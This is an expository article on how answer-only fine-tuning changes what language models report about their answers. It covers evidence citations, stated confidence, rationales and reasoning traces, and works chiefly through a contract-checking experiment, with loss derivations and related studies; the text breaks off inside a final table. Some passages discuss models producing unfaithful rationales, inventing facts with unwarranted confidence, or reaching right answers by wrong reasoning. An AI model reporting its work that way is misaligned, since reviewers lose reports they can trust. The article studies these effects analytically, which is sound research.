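# Side effects of narrow fine-tuning on a model's reporting of evidence, confidence and rationales

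## What models report about their answers, and what narrow fine-tuning is

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train such models on large amounts of general text, and organisations that use them often add a short round of training on a single task, such as checking contracts or screening research articles. This is called narrow fine-tuning, and it is nearly always meant to improve the model's answers. A general-purpose model can also write about its answers, including which passage supports a conclusion, how certain the conclusion is, and what steps led to it. Narrow fine-tuning can unintentionally change that writing too, and researchers have measured changes both for the worse and for the better.

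### A contract, a verdict and what comes with it

Suppose a company uses a model to check contracts against a fixed list of statements, such as that the recipient may share confidential information with its own employees. For each statement, the model reads the contract and returns a verdict on whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. It also returns a word-for-word quotation from the contract, a confidence score from 1 to 10, and two or three sentences of explanation. A reviewer who doubts the verdict can go straight to the quoted clause. To make the verdicts more accurate, the company fine-tunes the model on a large file of old contracts. The staff who reviewed those contracts recorded only their verdicts, so the training examples contain no quotations, confidence scores or explanations.

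Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*. They used ContractNLI, a public dataset that pairs every contract with the same 17 statements and in which human annotators have marked the passages behind each verdict. The researchers hid the marked passages during training and used them only to score the results. The training portion holds 7,191 verdicts and 559,215 decisions about whether a passage counts as evidence, or about 78 per verdict, which may help explain why organisations keep only the verdict. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download), for about 2.6 hours on a single graphics processor. On 2,091 new cases, the share of correct verdicts rose from 74.7% to 89.6%.

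If the company looked only at verdicts, it would call this a success and deploy the model. But the verdicts don't show whether the quotations, scores and explanations are still good, and asking that precisely requires defining some terms.

### How fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples that each pair a prompt, the text the model receives, with a target, the text it should write in reply. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the target more probable after that prompt, and the training loss measures how improbable the target still is. Fine-tuning does not need many examples. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and suggests historical data as one source.

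*Answer-only fine-tuning* is supervised fine-tuning on targets that contain only the final answer, with no evidence, confidence or reasoning. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) lists answer formatting and task-specific conventions among the things supervised fine-tuning can teach, so a model trained on short targets is also trained to write short replies. In the contract experiment, the short targets averaged 71 characters and contained only the verdict in a small wrapper. Nayakanti and colleagues trained a second version of the model on targets that also included an explanation and quotations, and these averaged 1,294 characters.

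Most narrow fine-tuning does not update all of a model's parameters. It usually uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A, so the adapted model computes with W₀ + BA (up to a scaling constant). The rank r, which is the width of the thin matrices, determines how many numbers are trained. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8. At those sizes, B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, while the full matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, which is 256 times as many. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that because post-training data are small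 and narrow, it seems wasteful to use a whole model's worth of parameters on them. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning's for equal performance, provided LoRA is configured correctly.

Since the original weights stay frozen, an operator can remove the adapter (the pair of thin matrices) to restore the original model and its reporting behavior. However, this does not prevent side effects while the adapter is in place.

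Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps between special markers before giving a final answer. The text between the markers is the *reasoning trace*. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) write the output as a pair y = (r, a), where r is the trace and a is the answer. Most fine-tuning datasets supply an answer but no trace. Training on them does not reinforce producing traces, so the model may stop producing them even while its answers remain good. Twist and colleagues observed such losses in open-weight models they had tuned with LoRA, even though LoRA leaves the original weights frozen. Their training targets included a written explanation before each answer, but no marked-off trace.

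#### Other ways to train on the same task

An organisation with richer records, or a stronger model to generate them, can train on full responses instead. *CARF* (2026), a study of screening scientific articles, trained one version of its model on the screening decision alone and others on a reasoning trace followed by the decision. All versions used the same prompt template, LoRA settings and set of about 3,860 articles. Only the target text differed, so someone looking at the training configuration might not notice the difference.

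A middle course is *loss masking*, in which the developer leaves chosen tokens out of the training loss so that training does not push the model to produce them. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trains a model to decide whether to intervene, keeps the model's own reasoning in the training text but computes the loss only on the final decision. The model sees reasoning before each decision but is not directly trained either to write it or to leave it out.

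Reinforcement learning does not use a target text. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a process in which the model produces several responses to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Even if the grader scores only the verdict, the model still writes its own traces during training, unlike in answer-only fine-tuning. But such a grader gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound argument, and OpenAI warns that a model can reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. A grader can also score the explanation, which accounts for half the score in OpenAI's worked example.

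The investment firm Bridgewater used reinforcement learning on a task much like the contract case. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes how the firm trained the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to sort financial documents the way its investors would. The firm reports that the model averaged 84.7% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 78.2% for the best general-purpose model it tried. The published results include accuracy and F1 (a score that combines the share of the model's flags that were correct with the share of relevant items it flagged), but no measure of how training affected the model's explanations. This seems typical of how organisations judge a tuned model, though it is only one case.

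According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from its remaining active customers after 6 January 2027. Open-weight models, which Nayakanti and colleagues, Twist and colleagues and Bridgewater all used, can be fine-tuned without such a service.

### The kinds of report and their uses

Here, a *report* is anything a model writes about itself or about the basis, certainty or origin of its answer. Reports differ in what a reviewer can do with them.

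An *evidence citation* is a quotation from, or pointer to, the source passage that a model gives as support for its answer. It lets a reviewer check the answer without rereading the document. A citation can fail because the quoted words are not in the document, or because they are there but are irrelevant to the question. String matching can catch the first fault, but catching the second takes judgement.

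A *rationale* is an explanation that the model gives the reader as part of the answer. A reviewer reads it to decide whether the stated grounds are good, and may pass it on to a client or colleague. A reasoning trace is similar but is used more for diagnosis. For example, Bridgewater's first training set came from non-expert labellers, and models trained on it did badly. When the team read the model's traces, they realised that many of the labels were wrong. They could not have learned this from accuracy figures, because accuracy was measured against labels of the same kind.

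Traces and rationales also vary in *faithfulness*, the degree to which the text reflects what actually produced the answer. A trace comes before the answer and so can influence it. In the prompt that Nayakanti and colleagues used, the verdict field comes before the explanation and the quotations, so the model fills those in after writing its verdict, though the prompt also invites step-by-step reasoning beforehand. *Why2Speak* excludes examples from training if the model's reasoning led to a wrong decision, because a replacement explanation written with the correct answer in view would be post hoc.

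*Stated confidence* is how certain the model's written answer claims to be, in words or numbers. A reviewer with several thousand verdicts and time to check a few hundred would start with the least confident. This helps only if less confident verdicts are wrong more often. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. A reviewer can also calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, or from how often repeated samples agree. This *computed confidence* is not a report, since the model never writes it, but it can serve the same purpose, and fine-tuning may affect it differently.

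An admission of ignorance is a statement that the model does not know or cannot tell, which leaves the case for a person to decide. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review", and it should use "needs review" when the policy doesn't address the question. The contract task has no such option. Its "not mentioned" answer is a definite claim about the contract and can be wrong.

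A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own behaviour, tendencies or mistakes. An auditor might ask the tuned contract model whether it leans towards finding contradictions, or ask it to find errors in its earlier verdicts. If the replies are true, they help the auditor decide what to test, but they don't replace testing.

### Four questions to ask of a tuned model

People who say that fine-tuning has damaged a model's explanations, or left them intact, may be referring to any of several measurements. Four questions distinguish these measurements.

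1. Does the report appear by default, when the prompt does not ask for it? This is *default reporting*.
2. Does the report appear when the prompt asks for it? This is *requested reporting*.
3. Is the report accurate? The test varies with the report: a citation should exist in the source and support the answer, a stated confidence should be calibrated, a trace or rationale should be faithful, an admission of ignorance should come where the model would otherwise have got the answer wrong, and a self-report should match observed behaviour.
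4. Does the model still hold the information or ability behind the report?

The fourth question is whether a loss is *suppression*, where the model keeps the ability or knowledge but no longer expresses it, or *erasure*, where the ability or knowledge is gone. The two can look identical from outside but need different remedies, because a better prompt may fix suppression but will not fix erasure.

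In the contract experiment, whether the same tuned model cited evidence depended on the prompt. It cited nothing when the prompt asked for the verdict alone. When a longer prompt also asked for quotations, it cited evidence in 93.4% of the 1,188 cases that have human-marked evidence, compared with 96.5% before training.

The absence of citations is weak evidence of a loss, because the short prompt prescribes an output with room only for the verdict. An untrained model that followed instructions would have cited nothing either. A fairer test of default reporting would use a prompt that neither requests citations nor rules them out. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) comes closer to this with a forty-word prompt that never mentions the trace or the citation format. Models trained on full traces with citations still produced both under that prompt. Nobody has run a comparable test on the contract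 model, so its default reporting is unknown.

Accuracy improved. The share of cases in which every quotation appeared word for word in the contract rose from 59.7% to 72.9%, and agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked rose from an F1 of 0.493 to 0.564. These figures come from one training run on one model and one dataset, but they show that answer-only fine-tuning does not always make requested citations worse.

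On the fourth question, a model that can find and copy the right clause when asked has evidently kept the ability to do so. Nayakanti and colleagues also suggest that the original model already had this ability and that training on verdicts brought out more of it. A failure to cite on request would have been harder to interpret, because training might have erased the ability or suppressed it too strongly for that particular prompt to overcome. In such cases, researchers sometimes use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) to test what information they hold.

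The results above concern only citations. The longer prompt also asked for a confidence score, but the scores hardly varied, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Scores that are nearly the same for every contract can't help a reviewer decide which ones to read first. It is not known whether training contributed to this lack of variation. The experiment also did not test whether the two- or three-sentence explanations were faithful.

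## How training on answers alone changes what a model writes

Training on answers alone can stop a model from giving evidence or explanations before or after its answer, even though the training file contains no instruction to leave them out. Each target begins with the answer and ends right after it, so the model can learn to start and stop its replies in the same places.

### The loss and the decisions it trains

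Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises the token-level cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a target made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each target token after reading the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a token with probability 0.10 adds 2.30. The last token is normally an end-of-turn token, which stops generation when the model produces it.

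Suppose the target is the one-token verdict "Contradicts" followed by the end-of-turn token. The loss then has two terms. The first trains the choice of opening token. If the model would have opened with reasoning or a quotation, training makes that opening less probable, because the probabilities of all possible openings add up to 1. The second trains what the model writes after the verdict. If it would have gone on to cite a clause, training makes it more likely to stop. The reasoning traces that Twist and colleagues saw disappear come before the answer, so whether they appear depends on the opening token.

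When a model is trained only on verdicts, the loss does not measure how well it continues a quotation it has already begun. This training therefore does not directly make the model worse at quoting, but it may do so indirectly, because the same parameters produce verdicts and quotations.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model kept writing after it had answered questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the scorer rejected correct answers as a result. The developers had left the end token out of the loss. When they put it back and kept the data, architecture and other settings the same, the model stopped after its answers and the scores recovered. The extra text was useless in this case, but an evidence citation can also follow an answer, and the loss penalizes both in the same way.

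The loss averages over the target's T tokens, so the end-of-turn token also counts for more in a short target. It is one of 30 terms in a 30-token target but one of 340 in a 340-token target. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), which trained models to write medical reports, found that extra weight on the end token could make the reports too short.

Loss masking changes which decisions count. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives each token a weight wₜ of 0 or 1:

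L = −(1/Σₜwₜ) · Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In one condition, only the tokens after the label "Answer:" have a loss weight of 1. This masks the reasoning, so the opening token has a weight of 0 and the loss doesn't train the model to produce it. Deleting the reasoning instead puts the answer first, so the loss trains the model to start with the answer.

### A toy example

The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that after the verdict a model chooses between stopping, with probability 0.10, and writing "Evidence", with probability 0.90. The model computes a score, or logit, for each option. Let g be the score for stopping minus the score for "Evidence". The probability of stopping is

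p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

so g starts at ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20. The target says to stop, so the loss on this token is −log p, and its slope with respect to g is −(1 − p). A training step of size 1 therefore raises g by 1 − p. The first step adds 0.90, which brings g to −1.30 and the probability of stopping to 0.21. Over five steps, the probability goes 0.10, 0.21, 0.37, 0.53, 0.64, 0.72. After 100 steps it is about 0.99.

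If the operator always takes the model's most probable token, the model cites evidence every time after the second step and never after the third. The probability of omitting the evidence has only risen from 0.37 to 0.53, but to someone who sees only the outputs, it looks as if the model has abruptly lost the ability to cite.

No training step makes stopping less likely, because the quantity 1 − p shrinks as p approaches 1 but never becomes negative. Counteracting this would require targets in which evidence follows the verdict, or an added penalty for departing from the original model. Ordinary monitoring would not reveal the problem. Held-out examples usually have the same format as the training examples, so a model that stops earlier also gets a better validation loss.

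### Whether the effect reaches other prompts

An operator also needs to know what happens when the prompt asks for evidence, or when someone uses the tuned model for another task. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. For a single token, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the relationship as

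Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here x is the training prompt, x′ is another prompt, π is the model's probability and η is the step size. G is the difference between the model's current prediction and the target, and its size in the toy example is 1 − p. K measures how similarly the model treats the two prompts, meaning how much a parameter change that alters the scores on one also alters the scores on the other. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability.

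If K is close to zero, the model's behavior on the other prompt hardly changes. In the toy example, suppose a second prompt also starts with a 0.10 probability of stopping and picks up a fifth of each change in g. Its probability of stopping is 0.17 after five steps and 0.30 after 100. The model would still usually cite evidence on that prompt, but almost never on the training prompt. In a real model, K varies between prompts and changes during training, so the spread is hard to predict without measuring it.

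Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, found that tuning a model on short answers to specialist questions can also shorten its replies to general instructions. They tuned three small models, already trained as assistants, on 9,600 questions and answers from technical documents and, separately, on 9,600 from biomedical articles. The answers averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the original models' replies to general instructions averaged about 340. After 300 training steps, the median reply on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, had fallen from 190 words to 20. Accuracy on IFEval fell by 45 percentage points on average. One prompt requested a letter, all in lowercase, asking a friend to vote. One of the original models wrote 155 words, and its tuned version wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

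These models still appeared to hold most of their knowledge. Their accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the researchers scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, without asking the model to write anything. Excessive brevity does not explain all of the IFEval loss, because success fell by 11 points on instructions about length but by 55 or more on instructions about structure or specific content. The benchmarks did not measure citations or stated confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about reporting.

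The spread also depends on how far training moves the parameters, and more steps can move them further. According to earlier work summarised in *HyperRepair* (2026), smaller learning rates reduce the damage, while longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to parameter changes. LoRA limits the directions in which the weights can move. When Shi and colleagues used it, scores on five benchmarks fell by an average of 13.7 points, compared with 28.1 for full fine-tuning. But accuracy on the new questions also rose less, by 5.1 points instead of 15.2, so some of the protection may come from having learned less. A smaller adapter might not help, because with little capacity it may be easier to learn "stop after a short answer" than "stop after a short answer if the prompt is about contracts".

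The clearest evidence for the role of context comes from Shi and colleagues, who compared penalties for departing from the original model. IFEval accuracy still fell by 43 points when they applied the penalty to the short training answers, but by only about 3 points when they applied it to the original model's own replies to general instructions. Such a penalty acts directly only on the passages it is applied to, and affects other passages only through the shared parameters.

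Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found much less spread. They took base models, which had no assistant training, and tuned each on a single task such as writing poems, recipes or solutions to school mathematics problems. Asked how US states got their names, the model tuned on poems gave an ordinary prose answer. The mathematics model used the style of its training solutions mainly on questions that resembled its training questions, but even its replies to unrelated questions commonly ended with four hash signs and a number, as the training solutions did. The exception was a model tuned on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game. The researchers suspect that this is partly because most games open with one of a few moves.

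The two studies are compatible. Hewitt and colleagues measured whether sensible answers appeared in base models, which had no established tendency to answer at length, while Shi and colleagues measured whether existing behaviour survived. The training texts also differed, since a poem or recipe is much longer than a 30-token answer. The experiment by Shi and colleagues is closer to the situation of a company that tunes an existing assistant on verdicts.

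Other results are also mixed. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that models tuned to make decisions kept their general language abilities, but training only on short inputs reduced correct predictions on long documents from 23 to 17. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), a tuned model cut off about one in three short stories, and its jokes consistently ended before the punchline.

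### Earlier observations of format specialisation

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) called this problem *format specialisation*, meaning that a model overfits to the form of its training outputs and uses that form on other tasks. They tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to reply "True" or "False". They then gave it general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, each with a worked example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its replies were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two replies to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

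The model learned the format before it learned the task. The researchers shuffled the labels, which kept the "True" and "False" format but removed any connection with the sentences. At the start of training, the parameter update from the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction as the update from the real data (a cosine similarity close to 1). After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2. Stopping early might therefore reduce accuracy on the task without preventing the change in format.

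Their remedy, ProMoT, trains in two stages. First, the developer freezes the model and trains only a *soft prompt*, a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input, which absorbs much of the format. Then the developer freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with it attached. Users remove the soft prompt for other tasks. Ordinary tuning reduced the share of correct TriviaQA answers from 17.6% to 0.2%, but ProMoT kept it at 17.6%. Training the soft prompt and the model at the same time gave only 0.8%, so training them in sequence mattered. Translation into German still got worse under ProMoT, so training had changed something besides the format, or the soft prompt had not absorbed all of the format.

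*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, describes a similar problem in InstructBLIP, an earlier model that answers questions about images. InstructBLIP's developers had trained it on a mixture of natural conversations and short answers. When a user asked whether an image was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, it replied "yes".

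Liu and colleagues blamed training prompts that did not say how long the answer should be. They thought freezing the language model had made the problem worse, because it left a small connecting module to control the length of replies. When they trained LLaVA, they added an instruction to the short-answer questions asking for a single word or phrase. This should make those questions less similar to ordinary prompts and so reduce the spread of short answers. However, their scores give little evidence that the instruction protected conversation. It raised the score on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, from 1,197 to 1,324, but the score on MM-Vet, which they used to test natural conversation, fell from 27.7 to 26.3.

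### Whether expert answers teach a model to hide confusion

If every target gives a definite answer, training also makes the model less likely to open with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". A September 2024 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, proposed another reason why tuned models rarely express doubt.

The argument starts with how models learn from human writing, which often contains facts they do not know. Treating those facts as true helps them predict the rest of the document. If a physics professor writes that a certain method is the gold standard, later paragraphs will probably assume the same. But when a model generates text, any fact in it that the model does not know is one it has made up, and it still continues as though a reliable source had supplied that fact. According to nostalgebraist, training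 on expert-quality answers strengthens this tendency because experts seldom write that they are confused or have just noticed a mistake.

Better training data is also difficult to produce. To write "I don't know" in the right places, an annotator must find out which questions the model can already answer, as well as knowing the correct answers.

According to the post, this is one of several causes and should occur only where training gives no clear signal against overconfidence. The post reports no experiment. A reader offered a counterexample from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which began to state a fact in its reasoning trace, did not have it, and went back to work it out. So a model that has learned from a lot of expert text can still show uncertainty. But OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length, so the example does not show what training on answers alone would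 do.

A simpler explanation is that models imitate their targets, which contain no admissions of ignorance. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model on expert answers and another on equally short and confident answers full of obvious mistakes, then measure how much less often each copy admits ignorance. The drop should be about the same in both copies if imitation is the whole cause, and larger in the copy trained on expert answers if expertise matters. Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, found that learning facts that were new to a model made it more likely to invent things. This finding fits both explanations, since such targets give a definite answer where the model had no knowledge.

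Imitation seems the more likely cause for contract verdicts, because one-word verdicts show the model that every question gets a definite answer but give little sign that an expert wrote them.

### Suppression and erasure as rival explanations

At first, training on answers alone is more likely to suppress a report than to erase the knowledge or skill behind it, because the loss acts directly on whether the model begins the report and only indirectly on that knowledge or skill. Three tests can help distinguish suppression from erasure.

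| Test | If the report is suppressed | If the report is erased |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Some prompt brings back an accurate report | No prompt does, or the report returns in form but is inaccurate |
| Retrain briefly on a few reports | Accurate reports return quickly, including on new cases | Recovery takes about as much training as learning the skill afresh |
| Train a probe on internal activations | The probe finds the relevant information about as well as before tuning | The probe does little better than chance |

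Changing the prompt is the easiest test, but the toy example shows that a request can easily be too weak. After 100 steps, g is about 4.6. If a request for evidence lowered g by 2, the tuned model would still stop with probability 0.93, whereas the same request would have reduced the original model's probability from 0.10 to about 0.015. A stronger test is to write "Evidence:" at the start of the model's continuation, which skips the point where the model would usually stop. The tester must then check the quotation, because a model can produce text that looks like a citation without being able to quote accurately.

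Brief retraining can itself teach the skill, so the tester should score cases that were not in the retraining data and compare the speed of recovery with how quickly a model that never had the skill learns it. A probe may detect information in the activations that the model can no longer use in writing, or it may work out the answer from traces of the input. The tester should also run the same probe on the original model as a baseline. Researchers have used both retraining and probes on models that stopped admitting ignorance.

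Other research on forgetting has found signs of both suppression and erasure. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that Kotha and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly skews how a model infers which task it faces and does not erase its capabilities. It also cites Luo and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on a series of tasks reduced MMLU performance by about 10%, a larger loss of knowledge than Shi and colleagues found after tuning on a single domain.

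The same model can show suppression and erasure at different times. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then on new biographies whose answers overlapped with those in B but not those in A. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. The model never saw A again, so its knowledge of A must have survived the collapse. In a simplified network, the researchers traced the collapse to a shift that moved all the old facts in the same direction, and removing that shift restored recall of A almost completely. The later decline came from separate changes to individual facts, which built up as training continued.

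Training on contract verdicts resembles the conditions for such a collapse, because the new answers use only a tiny part of the vocabulary. The comparison is loose, because Palit and colleagues tested recall of facts, not report writing. It also gives an operator little reason to expect that further training on verdicts would bring the reports back. In a pretrained language model, recall of the old facts recovered only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers, whereas the text of a contract determines the verdict.

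## Evidence citations after training on verdicts

The contract model cited evidence better when asked after training on verdicts alone. The copy that Nayakanti and colleagues at PwC trained on targets with quotations reached about the same evidence quality, so in this experiment the model didn't need quotations in its targets to cite well on request. The reason for the improvement is less clear, and researchers have measured losses in two related settings.

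### Two ways to train on the same verdicts

Both methods start from Qwen3.5-9B and the same recorded verdicts, and neither uses the human-marked passages. The researchers wrote two prompts with the same contract, statement and task. The shorter prompt requests only the verdict. The longer one also includes instructions to quote the evidence word for word, to choose a sentence or list item that makes sense by itself, and to quote nothing if the verdict is "not mentioned".

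Nayakanti and colleagues used the shorter prompt for answer-only fine-tuning, because training on bare verdicts under the longer prompt would have taught the model to ignore its request for evidence. They then tested the model's citations with the longer prompt, which had not been used in training. Accuracy was almost the same under the longer prompt (89.6%) as under the shorter one (89.9%).

The other method was *rejection sampling*, in which a developer generates many responses, discards the bad ones and trains on the rest. Qwen3.5-9B and a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, each answered every training case under the longer prompt. When a model's first verdict was wrong, Qwen generated 32 more responses and Gemma generated 8 more. The resulting 75,334 responses then went through two filters.

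The first filter kept a response only if its verdict matched the recorded one. At least one response passed for 6,938 cases, and the researchers dropped the other 253 cases. The second filter chose one of the remaining responses for each case. It set aside badly formed responses, then gave each quotation 3 points for an exact copy, 2 for a copy that differed only in details such as spacing or punctuation, 1 if at least 60% of its words appeared in a single stretch of the contract, and 0 otherwise. It chose the response with the highest average score, giving Qwen's own responses first priority in ties.

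Neither filter checks whether a quotation supports the verdict, so a response could pass both by copying an irrelevant clause exactly. The second filter also had limited effect, because the best responses tied in 70.6% of cases and only one candidate was left in another 7.6%. Qwen wrote about 80% of the final targets, so it was mostly training on its own successful responses. The whole procedure took 9.7 hours on a GPU, compared with 2.6 hours for answer-only fine-tuning.

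### Scoring the quotations

The researchers scored quotations on the 1,188 test cases that have human-marked evidence. The *verbatim rate* is the share of these cases in which the model quotes something and every quotation appears word for word in the contract, whether or not it is relevant.

For relevance, the researchers compared the quoted passages with the marked ones. Let TP be the number of passages that both the model and the annotators chose, FP the number that only the model chose, and FN the number that only the annotators chose. Then

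precision = TP/(TP + FP)

recall = TP/(TP + FN)

F1 = 2·TP/(2·TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the model's cited passages that annotators had also marked, recall is the share of marked passages that the model cited, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Before training, across all 1,188 cases, the model cited 844 marked passages and 173 unmarked ones, and missed 1,560 marked passages, so F1 was 1,688/3,421 = 0.493. After answer-only fine-tuning, the corresponding counts were 998, 134 and 1,406, so F1 was 1,996/3,536 = 0.564.

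| Measure | Before training | Rejection sampling | Answer-only fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts (all 2,091 cases) | 74.7% | 79.7% | 89.6% |
| Cases with any quotation | 96.5% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Verbatim rate | 59.7% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Verbatim rate among cases with a quotation | 61.8% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| Precision | 0.830 | 0.859 | 0.882 |
| Recall | 0.351 | 0.411 | 0.415 |
| F1 | 0.493 | 0.556 | 0.564 |

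Recall looks poor partly because annotators marked about two passages per case, while all three versions of the model usually quoted one. A reviewer who needs one good clause would care more about precision.

These figures all concern requested reporting. With only one run of each training method, the F1 difference of 0.009 is too small to rank them. The difference in verdict accuracy is much larger, but the comparison slightly favours answer-only fine-tuning, because that model also trained on the 253 hard cases that rejection sampling had to drop. The rejection-sampling model also gave 39 replies with no readable verdict, which counted as errors.

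### Whether better verdicts brought better quotations

Nayakanti and colleagues suggest that the quotations improved because the verdicts did. A model that wrongly answers "not mentioned" gives no quotation, so correcting the verdict also produces a quotation that the model could already find. They apply this explanation only to answer-only fine-tuning. The rejection-sampling model got nine fewer verdicts right on the 1,188 cases, so they attribute its better quotations to the quotations in its training targets.

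The published figures fit this explanation badly. If correcting "not mentioned" verdicts were the main cause, the tuned model would quote evidence in more cases. Instead, it quoted evidence in fewer, about 1,110 compared with 1,147 before tuning.

The verdict counts explain this fall. The original model answered "not mentioned" about 573 times and was right 533 times, so it gave that answer wrongly in about 40 of the cases with marked evidence. The tuned model gave it about 889 times and was right 808 times, so it was wrong in about 80. Since the prompt forbids a quotation after "not mentioned", the extra 40 or so wrong verdicts are enough to account for the 37 missing citations, and the model had not become less likely to cite evidence when the prompt allowed it.

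The improvement came from the cases in which the model quoted something. Before training, it matched 844 marked passages in about 1,147 such cases, or 0.74 per case. Afterwards, it matched 998 in about 1,110, or 0.90 per case. At the old rate it would have matched about 817, fewer than before. The rise in exact copying, from 61.8% to 78.0% of these cases, is also hard to attribute to better verdicts, since reaching the right verdict doesn't obviously help a model copy a sentence. The average length of the quotations hardly changed, so they didn't become much easier to copy either.

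Better verdicts may still explain some of the additional matches, since a model that confuses support with contradiction might also quote the wrong clause. Correct verdicts on the 1,188 cases rose from about 1,029 to about 1,065. Even if each of the roughly 36 extra correct verdicts came with two more matched passages, they would account for only about 72 of the 154 additional matches.

The rejection-sampling model's quotations also matched about 0.90 marked passages per case. The two methods' results are so similar that they probably share a cause. Both methods gave the model practice on the same few hundred long contracts, and both trained adapters on a copy of the model compressed to four bits per parameter, so either the practice or some repair of compression damage might have improved copying. Training a third copy on the same contracts with shuffled verdicts, as Wang and colleagues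 did with their true-or-false labels, could help as a control. If that copy also quoted more exactly, better verdicts could not be the reason.

The counts behind F1 also seem inconsistent with the scoring rule. As the researchers describe it, every case with a quotation should add at least one passage to the model's total, right or wrong. The original model quoted in about 1,147 cases, but its total is only 844 + 173 = 1,017, so the scorer seems to have left out quotations from at least 130 cases. If each of these had contained one correct passage, the original F1 would have been about 0.549 and most of the improvement would disappear. If each had contained one wrong passage, it would have been about 0.475 and the improvement would be larger. When the researchers looked only at the 1,037 cases in which all three versions gave a quotation that could be found in the contract, F1 still rose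 from 0.510 to 0.590, which makes the first possibility less likely. The verbatim rate is the more reliable of the two results because it doesn't depend on these counts.

### What one training run can support

The experiment used one training run per method, on one model and one dataset, so it can't show how much the results would vary across runs, models or datasets. The 95% interval for the F1 gain from answer-only fine-tuning, 0.053 to 0.090, reflects only uncertainty from the choice of test cases.

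Memorisation is a particular concern because ContractNLI, including its marked passages, has been public since 2021. Qwen3.5-9B may have been trained on it before fine-tuning, which could then have brought out memorised answers. The tuned model's 89.6% accuracy is close to the 89.2% of Span NLI BERT, an earlier system trained on all the marked passages. Nayakanti and colleagues propose asking the model the questions without showing it the contract. Guessing from the statement alone gives 65.9%, so a score well above that would suggest memorisation. Unpublished contracts would be a stronger test, though someone would have to mark the evidence in them.

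The experiment also doesn't test whether the models cite evidence by default, because the shorter prompt rules out citations. Results from *From Evidence to Judgment* suggest that fine-tuning may have few default citations to remove. Under its short prompt, models without task training scored 0.031 to 0.108 for grounding their answers in the supplied evidence, whereas models trained on full traces with citations scored 0.792 to 0.857. If Qwen3.5-9B behaves similarly, a test with a neutral prompt might find almost no citations before or after answer-only fine-tuning. The rejection-sampling model would be more likely to cite without being asked, since it was trained to write quotations, but nobody has tested this either.

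### Accuracy does not stand in for evidence quality

Nayakanti and colleagues gave the longer prompt to six systems, and the systems ranked quite differently on accuracy than on evidence. A company therefore can't assume that the model with the most accurate verdicts also has the best citations.

| System | Correct verdicts | F1 with marked passages | Verbatim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, answer-only fine-tuning | 89.6% | 0.564 | 72.9% |
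| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 0.493 | 48.7% |
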